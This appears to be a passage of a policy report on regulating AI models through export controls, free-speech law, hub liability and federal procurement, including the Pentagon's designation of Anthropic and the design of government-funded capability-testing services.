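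*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware could be one for very large models. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes and needs at least seven Nvidia H100 processors, which many attackers would have to rent. But cloud companies don't usually inspect what customers load onto rented machines, and requiring them to would expose lawful customers' private data. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed the same way, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop, so there is no comparable chokepoint.

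Others doubt that export controls are worth having. An essay in Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective" and proposes instead deciding how to release each model according to its risks. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims. It also argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. This partly supports MacCarthy, because a hub or cloud company can withdraw access without an export rule.

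A foreign developer can ignore an American ban on uploading. The Trump administration has reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need licences to receive American goods. According to Lawfare, it has also considered an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The listing would penalise Moonshot without removing its models from hubs, but liability would give hubs and cloud companies a direct reason to remove them.

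China could stop its own laboratories from publishing models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI, including open-weight models. *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke) describes a later Chinese proposal for new controls as a sign that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so now. Beijing would presumably use such controls for its own purposes, so the United States could not rely on them to stop a model that failed an American test.

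A ban after publication is therefore most useful against misuse by many people with little skill, such as routine fraud. It would protect much less against a small, determined group trying to make a biological weapon, so officials need to act against that danger before the model is uploaded.

### Export rules and published weights

It is unclear whether letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review argues that it probably doesn't, because the user receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it.

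Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. People can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory plausible. Export controls cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and that information might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But he doubts the theory would justify blocking all foreign access unless Anthropic's filters were failing. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought the existing law didn't clearly cover such access.

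Weights themselves fit the definition of an export better, because anyone who receives them has the technology. But the rules generally exclude material that is already public. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that the exemption could depend on a model's licence terms, so a model that people could download but not share freely might not have qualified.

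*The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as saying at the time that the benefits of letting developers publish open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". "Currently" suggests that BIS thought it could require a licence later. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before BIS enforced it.

Commerce might still try to stop an American developer's first upload with a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. The developer could argue that the exclusion protects the act of publishing. Once the weights are public, Commerce would have a much weaker case for treating another download as a controlled export.

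### Free speech and approval before publication

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech or publication before it happens. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. A law that required approval before publishing model weights might count as one, but a court would first have to decide whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers that question unsettled.

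The closest precedent is a case about encryption. In the 1990s, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, share an encryption program and a paper describing it. According to an essay in Lawfare, a federal district court ruled that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that opinion so more judges could hear the case, and never issued a new one.

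The same essay argues that the Constitution doesn't generally protect the distribution of weights. People write and read source code, but nobody can read a file of billions of numbers to learn what its developer thinks. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a chatbot's answer is hard to treat as a message from one person to another, because the chatbot may give an opinion about the Beatles that nobody at its developer holds. The essay still accepts that some AI laws could violate free speech.

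By contrast, another Lawfare essay argues that language models represent human expression so closely that they have a strong claim to be "pure speech". A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. A test limited to weapons capabilities would be more likely to survive than one that also examined political content.

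A court could also treat weights as partly speech and partly a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did. Similar reasoning could support a rule that tests whether a model can break into networks. A rule would be harder to defend if the model's main danger came from information that people could read and understand.

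Vagle recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whatever courts decide. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film licensing case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court and prove its case. A testing law modelled on that ruling would set a short deadline and require the government to justify in court any decision to block a release. The release default in the American AI Security Act would help meet the requirement to act quickly, while a licensing system with no deadline would be easier to challenge.

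### What a hub could be liable for

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A hub would argue that this covers uploaded weights. An injured person could reply that a model is a product and that the hub distributed it. Courts don't appear to have settled this question. A hub that compresses a model or offers it as a hosted service might have weaker protection than one that only stores the files.

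Section 230 also protects services that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. A hub that withheld a model that failed a test would therefore have a defence if the uploader sued.

Section 230's protection doesn't cover federal crimes, and Congress could require hubs to test uploads or remove failed models. A state would have more trouble doing so, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws. The reported presidential order on hosting Chinese models would need support from an existing statute. The main emergency powers law, which the government uses for sanctions, exempts "informational materials", and hubs could argue that this includes model weights.

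In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. A poor test score would not by itself make a model illegal. But if the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model and told a hub about it, the hub could probably no longer claim ignorance.

The same act forbids governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store. A requirement to test every upload could conflict with that ban, though a duty to check for copies of a specific prohibited model would be easier to defend. EU legislators could create an exception for capable models, but a single member state probably could not.

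A workable law could make a hub liable only after an official had named the failed model, identified its files by fingerprint and set a deadline for removing them. The hub could challenge the order in court while keeping the files private. It should not be liable for an altered copy that it had no reasonable way to recognise, since otherwise its safest policy would be to refuse uploads from anyone it didn't know.

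## Using government purchasing to require and pay for tests

A government can also refuse to buy models that haven't passed a safety test, or pay specialists to run the tests. Refusing to buy gives developers a commercial reason to submit their models, and it raises fewer free speech problems than requiring a licence because developers can still publish. Paying for tests gives officials results that their own staff don't have the time or skill to produce.

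### From a White House memo to a contract clause

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set rules for how federal agencies buy AI. The first, M-25-22 of April 2025, favours American products and adds duties on risk management and interoperability, according to the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026). The second, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI" by requiring contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and told them to amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

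Each agency then writes these policies into clauses that sellers have to accept. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, issued its clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. GSA avoided the wait for formal rulemaking by using a class deviation, an approved departure from the purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts. The clause covers products that have a language model as a material feature and that receive or produce government data, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

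The clause already has several parts that a testing requirement would need. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government can run automated assessments of a model's safety, bias and truthfulness, and can suspend its use at any time. Contractors must give notice of model changes, which could trigger a new test. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors may also be responsible for models they did not build, so a software company would have to get test evidence from the model's developer. But the published accounts do not mention a requirement to pass a dangerous-capability test before a sale.

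The clause became narrower as companies objected to it. GSA's March draft banned AI components that non-American entities made or controlled. The June draft dropped that ban, and the final version excludes products in which the language model is only incidental, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Companies would probably push just as hard to narrow a compulsory test.

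The Defense Department issued its own contract language in October. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's output appears to break the neutrality or truthfulness rules. Officials may also ask for information about evaluations and safeguards, depending on the risk. Federal buyers therefore have a more detailed procedure for handling biased answers than for handling models that could help someone make a weapon.

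### GSA's catalogue and shared platform

Agencies buy many products through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of approved sellers with pre-negotiated prices. Its sales exceeded $51.5 billion in fiscal year 2024, across all kinds of goods and services, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Plans Refresh of Major GWACs by End of January*. GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT in August 2025. State and local governments can also use the catalogue, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*, so a testing requirement there would reach far more buyers than one in a single agency's contract. GSA can also change many catalogue contracts at once through a mass modification.

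GSA also runs USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try models from several companies before buying. CAISI has signed a memorandum of understanding to help GSA and other agencies evaluate performance, security and functionality in everyday government work. GSA says CAISI will provide tools, advice on choosing benchmarks, and help with hands-on testing.

This is mostly an evaluation for buyers. A benefits office might use it to learn which model summarises claims most accurately, but not whether a model could break into a company network. The two agencies have not announced a requirement that models pass CAISI's tests before USAi offers them. They could add one without building a new platform, although CAISI would need more staff to test every update.

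### Denying contracts to companies that fail

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a much stronger condition in its May letter to the administration. According to CNA, the government would examine large developers' upcoming models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, and companies would have to pass this examination to be eligible for federal contracts. CAISI would lead the work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

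The proposal applies to the company as well as the product. If the government tested only what it bought, a developer could sell agencies an older, tested model and release a newer, untested one to the public. But a company-wide rule can be too broad. A developer could lose a contract for a harmless transcription service because its experimental model failed. Officials could instead bar the company from new contracts until it fixed the fault, and let agencies keep using its other products.

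The threat of losing contracts works best on companies that sell a lot to the government. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, including $200 million from federal contracts. It would lose 2% of its revenue by refusing the test, and might accept that to avoid delaying a major launch. A specialist that earns 60% of its revenue from the government would have almost no choice but to agree to the test. Large developers may also have indirect sales at stake, because cloud companies and defence contractors build government products on their models.

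Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that money alone doesn't always persuade a company to accept the government's terms. The company had a $200 million Pentagon contract but still refused terms it considered unsafe. The government might also find it hard to refuse to buy a model that fails the test. If that model were the best at finding flaws in federal networks, the agencies responsible for those networks would press for an exception.

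Purchasing conditions have little effect on free models. The OMB memorandum exempts language models that agencies acquire under free, open-source licences, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. An agency that downloads such a model often has no seller to sign a contract, and the government cannot threaten to stop buying from a foreign laboratory that sells it nothing. The government can still set conditions for an American company that puts the free model into a paid product. GSA's clause does some of this. It requires contractors to pass down its foreign-control terms for models with only open weights, but not for fully open models, whose developers publish their code and data.

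### A ban based on origin

The CHINA FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese models out of the government without testing them. Representative Gottheimer introduced it with Nick LaLota, a Republican, on 1 October as H.R. 10670, and it went to the House Oversight Committee. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes a wider ban on all Chinese-developed models. AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) reports that an earlier bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have covered AI from any country the United States treats as a foreign adversary.

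An agency handling military secrets might sensibly refuse any model from a rival state, because a test is unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor. But a model's origin is a poor substitute for a capability test. The bill would exclude a small Chinese translation model running on an offline computer, but not an American open-weight model that could write working cyberattacks.

The ban on software that relies on Chinese models could affect many products sold in the American market. In November, two Republican House committee chairmen called for a ban covering federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that their investigation found Anysphere had built the main model for Cursor, its coding tool, on a Chinese model from Moonshot. Under the bill, an agency might be unable to buy Cursor even though an American company sells it.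 Sellers would need reliable records of where their models came from, and many don't have them.

### The Anthropic designation

Officials can use the government's buying power for purposes unrelated to test results. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

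Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The department also designated the company under a second, narrower law, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

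Anthropic won the first ruling on 27 August, when a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law, which applies when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a product. The court found that enforcing contractual limits in good faith did not meet that standard. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

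On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges in the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but said that whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

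The government has a serious argument that commanders who depend on a model need to know it will do its job, and that a supplier that can update the model could restrict it at a bad moment. The court pointed to tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. The government had dropped its claim that the company could alter Claude Gov, its version for government customers, after deployment, but the majority thought Anthropic's control over training and possible updates was enough.

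Critics think the safety rationale came after the decision. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that Hegseth made his formal finding four days after the public announcement, without first completing the review the law requires. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also warned that the precedent would let any administration punish a company that had fallen out of favour. They pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign of what could be lost by excluding the company.

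The Pentagon could have dealt with its concern about reliability by ending its contract and buying another model. Barring other contractors from using Claude is easier to defend when Claude runs inside a weapon system than when a contractor uses it to draft reports.

The ruling also creates a problem for safety testing. A developer might train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons and pass a government safeguard evaluation because of those refusals. On the majority's reading, a defence agency that wanted answers to those questions could treat the same refusals as manipulation. Congress could prevent this by barring designations based on safeguards that government testers had required or approved. It could also require someone other than the buying agency to decide eligibility, using published test criteria.

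On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). A think tank aligned with Trump has also backed the Pentagon. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation remains in force for defence work despite the California ruling (National Law Review, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Civilian agencies can still buy from Anthropic under the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

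### Six ways to get tests done

An agency that wants to buy tests has to choose what kind of legal agreement to use. The times in this table are approximate and vary by agency.

| Form | Speed | Openness to new suppliers | Control of data | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid research agreement | Weeks to months | Any willing partner, but it gets no federal money | Negotiated | Mostly case by case |
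| Standard contract | Often 6 to 12 months or more | Open competition, with a lot of paperwork | Government usually gets broad rights to new work | Strictest |
| GSA schedule order | Often weeks | Listed sellers only | Depends on the schedule and the order | Similar to standard contracts |
| Other transaction agreement | Often 2 to 6 months | Good for companies new to government work | Negotiated | The agency has to write most of them |
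| Small-business research award | Months to apply, then about 6 months for a first study | Small American companies run for profit | Company keeps most rights for years | Moderate |
| Grant | Often 6 months or more | Good for universities and nonprofits | Recipient usually owns the work; government can use it | Mostly the recipient's own policies |

A cooperative research agreement lets a federal laboratory share staff and equipment with a company but not pay it. Such an agreement works for getting access to a developer's model, but it is a weak basis for a service that must deliver hundreds of results every day, because an unpaid partner has little reason to keep to a demanding schedule.

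A standard contract offers the best protection against conflicts of interest. Federal rules can exclude a company that would have to judge its own work or that helped write the contract's requirements. But these contracts are slow, and a losing bidder can delay the work for up to 100 days by filing a protest. Open-weight models trail closed models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks, so a test could be out of date before the supplier starts.

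A schedule order is faster because GSA has already negotiated the basic terms. It works well for renting processors or buying a standard file scanner. It is less suitable for weapons tests that must stay secret, because developers can study a product that many customers can buy. GovWin IQ's *OMB Pressures Agencies Away from Custom Solutions Toward Commercial Offerings* (2026) reports that OMB began scrutinising agencies that choose custom work over commercial products in 2026. An agency that needs secret test questions should be ready to justify an exception.

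Other transaction agreements fall outside most purchasing regulations, and only agencies that Congress has authorised can use them. The Defense Department often uses them for prototypes, and it can give a successful supplier follow-on work without another competition if it held one at the start. An agency could pay three companies to build competing tests and keep the best. Because fewer regulations apply, conflicts of interest are easier to miss, so the agency would have to add its own rules about the supplier's other clients.

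Small-business awards can pay for a new testing method, but METR and SecureBio couldn't apply because they are nonprofits. Both could receive grants, although federal law generally requires agencies to use a contract when they mainly want a service for their own use. A grant could therefore fund research into better biology tests, but an agency shouldn't use one to buy a year of test results.

Congress has also considered funding tests of AI that agencies already use. MeriTalk reports that a Senate spending proposal for 2027 would make at least $5 million available for AI-assisted attacks on civilian agencies' systems, to help secure them. The money would not pay for testing models before their public release.

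### The European Commission's tender

The European Union has bought tests of this kind on a larger scale. The Commission invited bids for a €9.08 million contract, divided into six lots, to give its AI Office technical help with enforcing the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Digital Europe Programme funds the contract, and bids were due on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

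| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| Risks to society, and a sixth lot for evaluation software | €2.28 million together |

The first four figures come from a forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, and the last is what remains of the total. The whole tender is about the size of CAISI's regular annual budget.

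Contractors on the risk lots hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how harm might happen and set thresholds for concern. They also build evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, according to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Commission can later give the same tests to another contractor.

A group led by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, won the first lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The group also includes SecureBio, SaferAI and GovAI. SecureBio (2026) announced the result on 3 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline for bids. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August, so the group had about six months to prepare. An agency that invited bids only after its testing law took effect would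 have no tests for much of the first year.

Dividing the work by subject lets the Commission hire biologists for one lot and hackers for another, and a weak supplier in one field doesn't harm the work in the others. But the same group helps set the thresholds for a risk and then builds the tests for it, so its tests may repeat any mistake in the thresholds. Before using the thresholds against a developer, the Commission can reduce this danger by having a different contractor review them.

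Experts are also scarce, so governments and developers often hire the same people. Besides the European work, SecureBio has a CAISI award, reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, and carries out reviews for Anthropic. That experience makes it a better tester, but the Commission should know about every such relationship and keep SecureBio's staff from judging a model they have already reviewed for its developer.

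### Buying a testing service for a hub

Suppose a hub receives 10,000 uploads a day and selects 500 of them for short behavioural tests, which CAISI decides to pay for. CAISI would first need an agreement with the hub, because a contract with a testing company does not give that company a right to the hub's private files. CAISI could sign an unpaid research agreement with the hub and a separate paid contract with the testing company.

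CAISI could start with a six-month trial in which three suppliers test the same models, then use the results to choose suppliers for the permanent service. It could pay for the trial through other transaction agreements if it has the legal power to use them.

The contract should specify the results CAISI wants as well as the number of staff. It might require an average of 500 tests a day, capacity for 1,500 on a busy day, and 95% of results within two hours. Each result would be "publish", "hold" or "not tested", with a log that another examiner could check. The supplier would have to run every model on an isolated machine and report any security failure within an hour. GSA's clause allows up to 72 hours to report security incidents, which is too long for a service that runs unknown files all day.

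CAISI should pay the same fee for each valid result, whatever the outcome, so the supplier has no financial reason to hold or clear a model. The contract should also exclude companies that sell testing to the hub's uploaders or that publish models there, as Nvidia does on Hugging Face.

#### Who owns the questions

The government should own the test questions, marking rules and logs, and the supplier can keep the general software it brings. GSA's clause divides ownership similarly, giving the government its data and any custom work while contractors keep their models and earlier inventions. It also bars contractors from training models on government data without permission. If the supplier owned the questions, CAISI might have to buy a new set when it changed suppliers, and the old supplier could sell practice versions to developers.

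#### How to check the results

CAISI can check the accuracy of the supplier's test by secretly uploading models to the hub whose abilities it already knows. It shouldn't use models with real weapons knowledge, because the hub would publish any that the test missed. It could instead train small models on facts about an invented poison and add questions about that poison to the secret test. If the hub doesn't select one of these models for testing, CAISI should count that as a failure of the hub's sorting, not the supplier's test.

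Suppose the contract requires the supplier to catch 90% of these models, and in one month it catches 93 out of 100. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%, so this result doesn't show that the supplier is meeting the standard. If it keeps the same rate over six months and 600 models, the range narrows to about 91% to 95%. CAISI should therefore base penalties on several months of results and make the models different enough that they don't all test the same weakness.

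A second supplier could also retest 2% of ordinary uploads, or ten a day. This would be a good check on false alarms but not on missed dangers, because if one tested model in 200 were dangerous, a year of retests would include only about 18 dangerous models.

CAISI's methods need checking too. The *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, records a contract of about £64,000 for outsiders to review how AISI assesses risk. A similar review of CAISI every year would cost little compared with the rest of the service.

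| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing for the tests | $51,000 |
| Four people to review doubtful cases | $400,000 |
| Three specialists to write and replace questions | $600,000 |
| Second supplier | $250,000 |
| Secret test models and outside review | $200,000 |
| Total | About $1.5 million |

The computing and review costs come from the earlier estimates for a hub, and the other costs are invented. On these figures, the service would use about 15% of CAISI's regular budget, and hiring specialists to write questions would cost almost 12 times as much as the computing. Computing is the smallest cost, so choosing the bidder with the cheapest processors would save an agency relatively little.

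#### How to keep a choice of suppliers

A supplier that has run the only testing service for three years is hard to replace, because it knows the hub's systems and CAISI's staff rely on it. CAISI could give one company 80% of the work and a second company 20%, and pay the second to run the whole service for one day every three months. This would show CAISI whether the second company can handle the full workload before an emergency requires it.

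Both suppliers should run the tests in a common format, such as the one used by AISI's free Inspect software, so CAISI can move questions from one to the other. The contract could last one year, with optional extensions, and require 60 days of help with a handover. CAISI would still need a few employees who can write questions and run the tests themselves. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a supplier's request for more money was reasonable, or whether a rival's cheaper bid would work.
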